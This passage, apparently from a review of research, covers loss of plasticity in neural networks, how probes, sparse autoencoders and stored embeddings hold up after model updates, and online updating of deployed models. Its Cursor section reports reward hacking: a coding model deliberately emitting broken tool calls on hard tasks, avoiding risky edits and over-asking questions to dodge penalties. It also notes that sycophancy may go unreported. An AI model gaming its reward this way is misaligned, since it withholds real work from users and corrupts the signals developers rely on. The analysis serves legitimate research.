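In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise 100 classes of image, starting with five and adding five at a time. They compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to lower accuracy, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. Forgetting doesn't explain the loss, because the network kept training on the old classes.

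The decline was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking over about 3 million time steps and then began to fail, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million time steps, it failed in every attempt. The robot's own behaviour determines what data it receives, so that data can change even in a fixed environment.

Researchers disagree about how much abrupt changes contribute to loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is smaller when one task blends gradually into the next, and suggests blending tasks artificially to reduce it. But Dohare and colleagues found loss of plasticity even in a small test problem where the inputs changed slowly, one binary digit at a time. Gradual change may reduce the loss without preventing it.

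### Why plasticity declines

The first task and the 2,000th differ only in the weights the network starts with, so some property of the initial random weights must make learning easy. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline.

First, more units fall silent, as the two-weight network's hidden unit does when w is negative. In one series of tasks with shuffled handwritten digits, up to 25% of units were silent after 800 tasks. With Adam, the figure rose early to about 60%. A silent unit in the first layer could never recover, because all the inputs were zero or positive.

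Second, the weights grow, which can slow learning, as it does in normalized layers. Third, the units become more alike, so a layer with many active units may still produce only a few independent patterns for a new task to use.

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, proposed a more general explanation, that the loss becomes flat in most directions. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the curvature at the start of each task in a series of ImageNet tasks. At task 50 the loss curved upward in many directions, but by task 300 it was nearly flat in all but a few.

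The linear approximation shows why this would slow learning. Each step multiplies the part of the error associated with an eigenvalue k by 1 − ηk. With a learning rate η of 0.1, 100 steps almost eliminate an error with k = 1 but leave 99% of one with k = 0.001. Prakash and colleagues argue that the other proposed causes are aspects of this collapse, since a silent unit adds no curvature and a unit that duplicates another adds no new direction. In their experiments, remedies designed for different causes all prevented the collapse. Their own remedy, which combines a penalty on large weights with one that keeps the units' activity varied, also prevented it.

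Even so, a healthy average does not guarantee that a network can learn a particular task. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove this with simple counterexamples in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Suppose 98 of 100 possible inputs each activate their own hidden unit, the other two activate none, and all the outgoing weights are zero. The layer produces 98 independent patterns out of a possible 100, so it looks healthy. But if the next task requires 0 for the first 98 inputs, and 1 and −1 for the last two, every gradient is zero and the network never learns the last two answers.

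Wang and colleagues propose measuring a network's ability to learn a new task by how strong the task's gradients are and how well they agree across batches. In two standard tests, this measure ranked checkpoints by their ability to learn more reliably than measures that ignore the correct answers. It requires labelled examples of the new task, so a developer can't use it to certify that a network will be able to learn tasks that aren't yet known.

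### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few little-used hidden units with new random ones. Each training step begins with an ordinary backpropagation update. The program then does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates the unit's utility, a running average of the size of its activity times the total size of its outgoing weights:

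   utility ← 0.99 · utility + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|outgoing weights|

2. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies that number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it selects the old-enough unit with the lowest utility. It draws new random incoming weights for that unit and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. It then subtracts 1 from the total.

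With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the program replaces one unit about every 200 steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that adding it does not change the network's output. Those zero weights also give the unit zero utility, so without the age limit the program might replace it before it had learned anything.

The two-weight network at u = 2.8, w = −0.7 was stuck with an output of 0 for x = 2, instead of the correct 1. Its hidden unit is inactive, so the unit's utility decays toward zero and the program eventually replaces it. If the new weights are u = 0 and w = 0.5, the output is still 0, but now h = 1. The gradient for u is the error times h, or −1, so the next step raises u and learning resumes. If the new w is negative, the unit stays inactive until the program replaces it again.

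Continual backpropagation performed best on the paired ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment. With a small penalty on large weights, it also let the robot keep improving for all 50 million steps. Shrink and Perturb, an older method that shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise, also helped in the image experiments.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component in addition to gradient descent, but their results only partly support this. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks without added randomness. On the shuffled digits, the same penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it.

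None of these methods is designed to prevent forgetting. Continual backpropagation, for example, can reinitialize a unit that has low utility for the current task even if it was important for an earlier one.

### Plasticity in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

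At first, more training on the eight languages made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese. Eventually the trend reversed at every size. The reversal began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins:

onset = 0.000013 · P^0.827

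where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts an onset after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, about 9 trillion. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported compatible results in 2025. Their 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline after 2 trillion. The formula is still an extrapolation from much smaller models, two of which did not fit it well, and the measured effects were small.

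The decline also appeared in the three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching between languages was not the only cause. None of the usual internal signs consistently accompanied the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, had no increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for many cycles after the decline had begun.

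Ren and colleagues, whose token forces helped explain forgetting, found a possible cause in the readout, the final layer, which every error signal must pass through to reach the earlier ones. If g is the token force and W is the table of readout weights, with one row per token, the share transmitted is

R = ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

averaged over the tokens of a task. Suppose tokens A and B have readout weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the force is (1, −1), which pushes A up and B down. The transmitted signal is (1, −1) and R is 1. If training changes the readout weights to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the same force transmits only (0.2, −0.2), and R falls to 0.04. The earlier layers then receive one fifth of the original signal, although each token's readout weights have the same length as before.

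Ren and colleagues trained language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text and measured R along the way. For biomedical text, neither R nor the ability to learn more declined. R fell for maths, programming and general questions, and later checkpoints learned these more slowly. Resetting the readout to its original weights before training on these subjects restored part of the lost ability. This helped more where R had fallen further, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across models, tasks and checkpoints.

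Restoring the old readout is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, but the recovery was only partial, so the readout is not the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues also leave the optimizer's role open. Adam would largely cancel a weakening that affected every gradient equally, so the change in R must matter in some other way when a model trains with Adam, perhaps by altering which signals dominate. Because restoring the old readout discards whatever that layer had learned, they present it as a test of the explanation, not as a method for deployed models.

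### Is drift useful?

Since both freezing and long training can impair learning, drift might help keep a network able to learn, a possibility that Van der Veldt and colleagues consider in their review. Neuroscientists have suggested that drift helps brains take in new information, and brains constantly replace their synapses. Continual backpropagation and Shrink and Perturb do something similar when they return weights toward random values, which probably changes the network's activity on old tasks. Combining such methods with replay might produce a network that keeps its old skills and its ability to learn while its representations drift. Drift might also lead a network to weights that tolerate disturbance better.

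The review nevertheless concludes that drift is a by-product of balancing old and new learning, not the means. Replay lets hidden activity change, but it protects old tasks by retraining on them, and the drift does not obviously help. In the proposed combination, the fresh random weights would maintain plasticity, and drift would be a consequence.

Si and Qin's anchoring experiment is compatible with either view. Anchoring blocks both the changes needed for new tasks and changes that make no difference, so the harm it does is not evidence that drift itself is useful. Si and Qin point out that a better-designed anchor might suppress drift with less harm. At least one kind of drift cannot help, since rotating the hidden layer of a linear network leaves its response to every later SGD step unchanged.

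Evidence also conflicts on how new learning affects drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite Pashakhanloo's work as suggesting that additional tasks speed up drift in artificial networks, but in mice, exposure to new environments slowed the drift of activity for a familiar one. To separate the two views, Si and Qin propose experiments that vary drift while matching how well networks retain old tasks and learn new ones, and how far their weights move.

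## Tools that read a network's internals after an update

Suppose a tool, such as a simple probe, reads the two-weight network's hidden activity h and fires when h exceeds 0.75. For the input x = 1, the weights (2, 0.5) give h = 0.5, so the tool doesn't fire. If noisy training then balances the weights at (1, 1), the same input gives h = 1 and the tool fires, even though the network's output is still 1.

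The reader still ranks positive inputs in the same order as before, because h grows with x at both settings. Only the cut-off has moved, from x = 1.5 to x = 0.75, and raising the threshold to 1.5 would restore the old behaviour exactly. A test of the ranking would therefore not detect that the reader now wrongly fires on inputs between 0.75 and 1.5.

### When a fixed linear reader survives

Most probes are linear. They compute

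score = p · a + c

where a is the list of activations, p is the probe's own list of weights and c is a constant. If an update changes the activations by Δa, the score changes by p · Δa. Motion at right angles to p therefore has no effect, however large it is. A probe with p = (1, 0) gives the same score to (3, 1) and (3, 8), but a score 1 lower to (2, 1).

With thousands of activations, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random change in the activations typically has only about 1/64 of its length along p, the direction that a probe reads. Updates aren't random, though, and training could push activity along exactly that direction.

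If motion along p raises every score by 2, the ranking stays the same but more inputs cross the threshold. The ranking gets worse only if some scores change enough relative to others to put inputs in the wrong order.

### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos measured both the rotation and its effect on probes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both kinds contain alarming words. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process is safe. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was a reasoning model made by training the base model on DeepSeek-R1's written answers, a form of distillation. The other was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat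 model.

The main metric was AUC, which measures how often the probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Tsatsos also measured the angle between the old and new "safety directions", each running from the average activity for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC change | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: AUC change |
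|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated about as much as 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety.

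An old probe keeps most of its ability to separate safe from unsafe prompts after the safety direction rotates by 30 degrees. If the two kinds of prompts formed round clouds of equal spread, a probe at an angle θ to the new safety direction would keep a share cos θ of the separation between them, which is 86% for the distilled 14B model. A fresh probe on this model has an AUC of 0.923, so a probe that kept 86% of the separation would have an AUC of about 0.889. The old probe did better, at 0.903. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%.

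Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights. Suppose the weights are p = (1, 0, 0), and the safety direction, which is the difference between the average unsafe and safe activity, changes from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1). The direction has turned by 37 degrees, but the gap along p is still 2. This explanation is tentative, since it is based on four model families and the instruction-tuned models did not show the same pattern.

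The probes' thresholds transferred less well than their rankings. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, the AUC of the transferred probes changed by −0.015 to +0.053. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Shire and Kim's frozen probes showed the same pattern.

The probes may also have learned to detect alarming wording, which is easier than detecting harmfulness. On XSTest they clearly beat a classifier that saw only the text and had an AUC of 0.728. On OR-Bench, however, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the weakest probe only 0.669. Distillation is unlikely to change how the network responds to alarming wording, so that response may account for some of what survived the updates.

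The kind of training affects how far the activity moves. In a preliminary run, the distilled models' activity had an average cosine of 0.79 to 0.96 with the base model's activity for the same prompt (an angle of roughly 16 to 38 degrees). For models trained from the same four bases by reinforcement learning alone, the cosine was at least 0.9998 (about 1 degree), and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. That change was too small to test whether a probe still works after a larger one. These reinforcement-learning models also all came from one project, and other reinforcement learning could move activity much further.

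### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is more vulnerable to updates than a single probe. It has thousands of linear readouts, one per feature, but keeps only a few features active at a time and reconstructs the network's activity from those. An update can therefore make the reconstruction less accurate, or leave it intact but change which features it uses.

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. For Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of this ability, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. Transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions. It also failed on a few tokens with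 extremely large activity, such as the marker that opens a text. These made up less than 1% of all tokens, but they caused errors that spread through the model.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) examined which features the autoencoder used to reconstruct the activity. Across six pairs of base and chat models, switching from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained part of the activity by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. But for the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activity differed most, the autoencoder often used different features. Of the 100 features active for each token, typically only about 18 to 67 were the same in both models. Some of this difference may come from features that only just made the top 100.

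After this change, feature descriptions written for the base model can mislead even when the reconstruction looks good. In one model pair, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and only five were the same in the base and chat models.

Repeated updates can make the problem worse. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models for five rounds, each time on text generated by the previous version. Control models received the same amount of training on real text. For the smaller model, the frozen autoencoder's performance fell further below its performance on the control with each round. For the larger one, the damage depended strongly on the layer. The models trained on generated text also became worse at predicting real text, so the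 changes in their internals came with a loss of performance.

Further training of the autoencoder largely restored its reconstruction. In the smaller model, probes that used all the features also recovered, but probes limited to a few features still did worse than on the control. This can happen if, for example, one feature originally records property P and another records property Q, but the retrained autoencoder stores (P + Q)/√2 and (P − Q)/√2 instead. The two new values together contain the same information as the old ones, so the reconstruction is just as good. But the first feature is now 0.71 both for an input with only P and for an input with only Q, and neither feature alone identifies P.

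An autoencoder's failure to adapt can also be useful. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a frozen autoencoder to detect changes in a model after fine-tuning. Because the autoencoder stays the same, any difference in how its features respond to the same input must come from the model.

### Carrying a tool across with a map

A developer who can run both versions of a model can convert the new activations to suit an old tool instead of building a new tool. In the two-weight network, the move to (1, 1) doubled h for every positive input, so halving the new h before passing it to the reader makes the old threshold correct again. For a large model, the developer can run the same prompts through both versions, without needing labels, and fit a linear map between the two sets of activations.

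Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested such maps on 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Most of these models are much less closely related than a model and its update. The researchers carried three tools from one model to another: a direction for picking correct answers, a probe for whether a review is positive, and a steering direction that makes a model decline requests when added to its activity. They measured recovery, which is the improvement from the carried tool divided by the improvement from the receiving model's own tool, both compared with using no tool. If a model scores 40% without a tool, 80% with its own and 72% with a carried one, recovery is 80%.

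The results depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map:

| Tool | Map fitted to ordinary questions | After adding unlabelled prompts like those the tool reads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA | 77% recovery | 98% recovery |
| Correct answers, ARC | 16% recovery | 88% recovery |
| Steering direction | 54% recovery | 102% recovery |
| Sentiment probe | 81.7% accuracy | 89.6% accuracy |

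The receiving models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5% accuracy. Accuracy depends on a threshold as well as a ranking, so the map evidently preserved both. Random directions recovered almost nothing or did worse than using no tool.

The ARC result is odd at first sight, because the ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC. But the tool reads a question followed by a possible answer, and the map had seen only questions. Armstrong and colleagues explain this as a lack of coverage. Their fitting method includes a penalty λ that keeps the map's numbers small. If two models' activations are linearly related, and the fitting prompts have a total squared variation v along some direction, the map carries a share

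v / (v + λ)

of any tool that lies in that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with v = 1,000 keeps 99% of its strength, while one with v = 1 keeps only 9%. If the prompts never vary along the direction that a tool reads, the map sends the tool to zero.

A developer can calculate this coverage without labels, and it tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs. But the developer must know which inputs the tool is for, and coverage can't show whether the two models are linearly related on those inputs. Armstrong and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used similar maps to transfer autoencoder weights between models of different sizes. They propose training an autoencoder on a small model and moving it to a larger one to save computation.

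### Stored vectors from an older encoder

Search systems often use a neural network called an encoder to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers, which the system stores. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the system returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Suppose documents A and B have the stored vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a query about A also gives (1, 0). An update then rotates all the encoder's outputs by 90 degrees. The new encoder would work exactly as well as the old one if it also re-encoded the documents. But with the old stored vectors still in place, the query about A now gives (0, 1), which is the vector for B. The system returns the wrong document without raising an error, because the new vector has the same format as the old ones.

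The most direct remedy is to re-encode every document, which can be slow and expensive for a large collection. Other models may also depend on the vectors. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* that moving LinkedIn's models to a new version of its embeddings often took months or even quarters, because the models needed retraining. They instead learned a linear map from each new version to the previous one. Models that received the mapped vectors performed as well as before in tests on live traffic, without retraining.

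Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, used a similar map for search. The system encodes each query with the new model, maps the result into the old space and searches the old vectors. Vejendla fitted the map using 20,000 documents from a collection of a million, with each of the 20,000 encoded by both models. On text, searches with the map found 95% to 99% as many of the right documents as full re-encoding would, compared with 59% to 72% without it. When the old model was of a much simpler type, the best map reached only 71.5%. A single map also did poorly in an artificial test where the vectors for different kinds of document had moved in different ways.

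These percentages compare the map with the new model, but a developer can also keep the old one. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares maps with the old model for 15 pairs of models. In one typical pair, the old model put 83.35% of the relevant documents in its top ten and the new one put 88.05%, so a map has to preserve 94.7% of the new model's performance to match the old model. The best of five kinds of map preserved 64%. A map beat the old model in only one pair, by less than half a percentage point.

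The two studies disagree about more than the baseline. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, a simple rotation map preserved a median of about 60% of the new model's performance. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted a document as correct if the new model would have returned it. Zhao and colleagues mostly used real questions and documents judged relevant to them. Poor coverage could explain part of the gap between the results, but Zhao and colleagues also fitted maps to queries, and those maps did not close the gap.

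Zhao and colleagues had more success when the old system retrieved 50 documents for each query and the new model re-ranked them, encoding any it hadn't yet encoded. In the typical pair, this came within 0.23 percentage points of the new model after encoding 26% of the collection. But this only postpones the work, because the developer must keep the old vectors until the new model has encoded every document.

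### When the encoder keeps training

Those experiments mostly replaced one model with a separately trained one. Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Query Drift Compensation*, studied a case closer to an online update. They trained one encoder on five search tasks in a row and stored each task's documents with the encoder as it was at the time. After each stage, they ran the new task's queries through the encoder before and after training and averaged the differences to get a shift, Δ. To search an older task's documents, the system computes

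corrected query = new query vector − Δ

and adds up the shifts if there have been several updates.

They also tried compatibility training, which adds a penalty to the loss when the new encoder's vectors for the current queries and documents point in a different direction from the old encoder's. The table gives the average search score out of 100 over all five tasks. The score is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

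| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, old document vectors | 49.4 |
| Compatibility training | 50.8 |
| Re-encoding all documents | 50.1 |
| Shift correction | 53.5 |
| Compatibility training and shift correction | 54.1 |
| Training on all five tasks together | 54.1 |

Re-encoding the documents helped surprisingly little. It puts queries and documents back in the same space, but with an encoder that has partly forgotten the older tasks. Goswami and colleagues also found that document vectors moved further than query vectors, perhaps because documents are longer, so the two no longer matched well even under the same encoder. Keeping the old document vectors preserved what the encoder had learned by the time they were stored.

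Compatibility training has a drawback, as anchoring did in Si and Qin's experiments. Without the shift correction, the score on the fourth task fell from 68.2 to 63.7.

The shift correction works only if most vectors move in roughly the same way. It could not repair the 90-degree rotation, where the vector for A moves by (−1, 1) and the vector for B by (−1, −1). The average move is (−1, 0), and subtracting it from the vector for a query about A gives (1, 1), which is equally close to both stored documents.

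The method also requires the developer to know which task a query belongs to. A developer who knows this could instead keep a copy of the encoder from each stage and use the matching one. Zhao and colleagues recommend this comparison. The encoders' scores immediately after learning each task average about 54.7, slightly better than any method in the table. The correction's advantage is that the developer has to run only one encoder.

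### Parts that keep learning

Stored vectors are an example of a more general problem. If two parts of a system exchange representations, and each part changes its own independently as it learns, the exchanged representations will gradually stop carrying the right information. A long-term memory is especially vulnerable because its contents may go unused for years. Refreshing them after every change would keep them readable, but the work required grows with the size of the memory.

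This argument is persuasive only where nothing makes the parts change together. In the two-weight network, the second weight, u, also reads h. As noisy training raises w from 0.5 to 1, it lowers u from 2 to 1, so the output for x = 1 stays near 1. Backpropagation keeps the two weights matched because a mismatch produces an error, and the error changes both weights. The threshold reader's mistakes never enter the loss, so training doesn't correct them.

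A reader can also keep working without being changed if the training loss includes its errors. If a developer freezes u at 2 and continues training w, the loss keeps w near 0.5, so h doesn't drift and the threshold reader keeps working too. Anthes and colleagues saw a similar contrast in networks with fixed output layers, which continued to work while classifiers fitted separately to the same activity failed.

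A tool can keep working for some time without correction. Tsatsos's probes received none, yet their rankings survived rotations of up to 35 degrees, and many sparse autoencoders still reconstruct a chat model's activity well. Uncorrected parts are at risk, but how quickly they fail depends on how much of the motion lies in the directions they read.

One way to protect such parts is to keep the message format fixed and let each part learn a translation into it. LinkedIn's maps do this for its embeddings, so the encoder can change while the models that depend on it still receive vectors in the old format. A system that updates often would have to either fit a new map into the original format after each update or pass its vectors through a growing chain of maps. Vejendla did not test how errors accumulate in such a chain.

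## Updating models that are already in use

Any change to a deployed model's weights can disrupt the tools and stored vectors that depend on them and make the model forget what it learned earlier. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives forgetting as the reason current language models are largely static. Most developers therefore keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, but practice in 2026 varies widely.

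Some systems never change the weights and let the model keep notes instead. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that writes a short rule after each customer conversation and searches its rules during later ones. Some developers release a new version every few months, after training and testing it separately. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has replaced the weights of some of its models several times a day. CLaaS, an experimental system, trains a model in the background while it serves requests and loads the new weights as soon as they are ready.

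After Cursor described its method, SpaceX bought the company, completing the purchase in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still lists the method among its announcements but gives no update schedule for the current model, Composer 2.5.

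### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor first tried frequent updates on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

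0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show the suggestion only if p is above 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of use, that is about as many accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and fewer rejected ones.

The training method, called policy gradient, uses the formula

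gradient of average reward = average of (reward × ∇ log probability of the action)

Backpropagation computes the gradient term (∇) used to update the model. The update has to average over actions taken by the current model, so data from an older checkpoint no longer matches exactly once the weights have changed. Cursor therefore sent each new Tab checkpoint to users and collected fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

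In 2026 Cursor applied the same idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. A program turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates a change to all the model's weights.
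4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, which include CursorBench. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this as a benchmark of real-world software engineering.
5. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a live-traffic comparison for Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first figure is also hard to interpret alone. If it measures the share of edits that survive, a model could raise it by attempting only safe edits.

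### Two faults in the reward

At one point, Composer learned to avoid risky edits. It also learned to break the tool calls it needs to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

The reward scheme alone can produce the broken calls that Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and a broken call earns nothing because Cursor throws the example away. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, a valid attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the gradient makes valid attempts less likely. The probabilities of all the model's actions add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely, even though no broken call was rewarded. To correct this, Cursor included the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call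 also earns −1, a valid attempt is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

The second fault encouraged Composer to ask too many clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so asking a question was better than making an edit that would probably earn a negative reward. The same incentive taught Tab to make no suggestion when p was below 25%, as intended. But Composer's reward didn't penalize asking too often, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

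In both cases the gradient followed the reward that Cursor had written, so the computed rates could be accurate and still lead to broken calls. A better optimizer might even have found the loophole sooner. If backpropagation had failed, the rates would have been wrong, and nudging a few weights by hand would have revealed the error. Cursor fixed both faults by changing what the reward counted, without changing how it calculated the gradient.

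Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas users notice when their work doesn't get done. But users are unlikely to complain about a fault they can't see, or about a change they like, such as the model becoming too willing to agree with them.

### Facts in the weights or in the prompt

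Cursor did not compare its updates with a frozen model that keeps notes. Several 2026 studies made this kind of comparison, and the better approach depended on what the model had to learn.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the model on each fact with LoRA and merged the added weights into it before starting the next. In one version, the training data repeated the same statement in two formats, and in the other it had 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

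After training on the 20th fact, the model correctly answered 1% of new questions about the earlier facts if the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. Retention depended on how the researchers trained the model on the later facts. In a separate test with ten later facts, varied training on those facts raised retention of an earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points, while varying the earlier fact's own training made little difference.

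Putting the relevant fact in the prompt worked much better than writing it into the weights. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the original model scored 83.3% with the fact in its prompt, compared with 45.6% for facts written into the weights earlier. The two tests used different invented facts but the same question types and strict marking. The prompt method also had an advantage because the researchers always supplied the right fact, which a real system would have to find.

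Even with varied examples, the 20 updates also lowered the model's average score on a small set of unrelated tests from 81.0% to 62.3%. O'Neill and colleagues did not control how far each update moved the weights, and repeated statements moved them further than varied examples did, so part of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller weight changes.

The model could retain traces of a fact after it stopped answering questions about it correctly. In the repeated-statement runs, when the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability from its original training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. These results suggest lost access rather than erasure, though O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the old answers could be recovered.

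### Skills, habits and changing tasks

Weight updates did much better in a test where the model had to learn a general habit. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model rules to follow, while another model played a user trying to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. CLaaS stored the defender's conversations and their results, and repeatedly trained a set of LoRA weights on random samples of them. The researchers split 100 scenarios into five groups and gave them to the defender in order. The table shows the percentage of successful defences, averaged over nine runs, and how many points the defender lost on earlier groups.

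| Method | Later groups, before training on them | Points forgotten | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| Weight updates, PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Weight updates, self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The three weight-update methods are all forms of reinforcement learning. Self-distillation did best, partly because it learned from written feedback as well as a score. It scored 61.2% on scenarios it had not yet trained on, which is good evidence that it learned something general. With REINFORCE++, reusing each conversation for up to 25 updates improved performance, but at 50 updates performance became unstable because the conversations came from a version of the model that was by then too different from the current one. The comparison covers only one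 way of learning from a prompt, and the examples used for it left the model slightly worse than no learning at all. A well-organised memory might have done better.

Tablan and colleagues tested such a memory on 97 simulated banking tasks, each attempted four times. The agent could already search about 700 policy documents. After a failed attempt, it received the correct actions and wrote a rule for next time. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the memory and 17.0% with it, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. When the feedback showed only whether the attempt had succeeded, Mistral reached 10.3%.

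Almost all the improvement came when the same task returned. Each model's first attempts at a task succeeded about as often as they did without memory, even late in the order, when the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks. This may be because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule, but it is a different kind of learning from the one in CLaaS. The memory did have one advantage over weights, because another model could read it. Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with the rules Claude had collected. The feedback was always correct, each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

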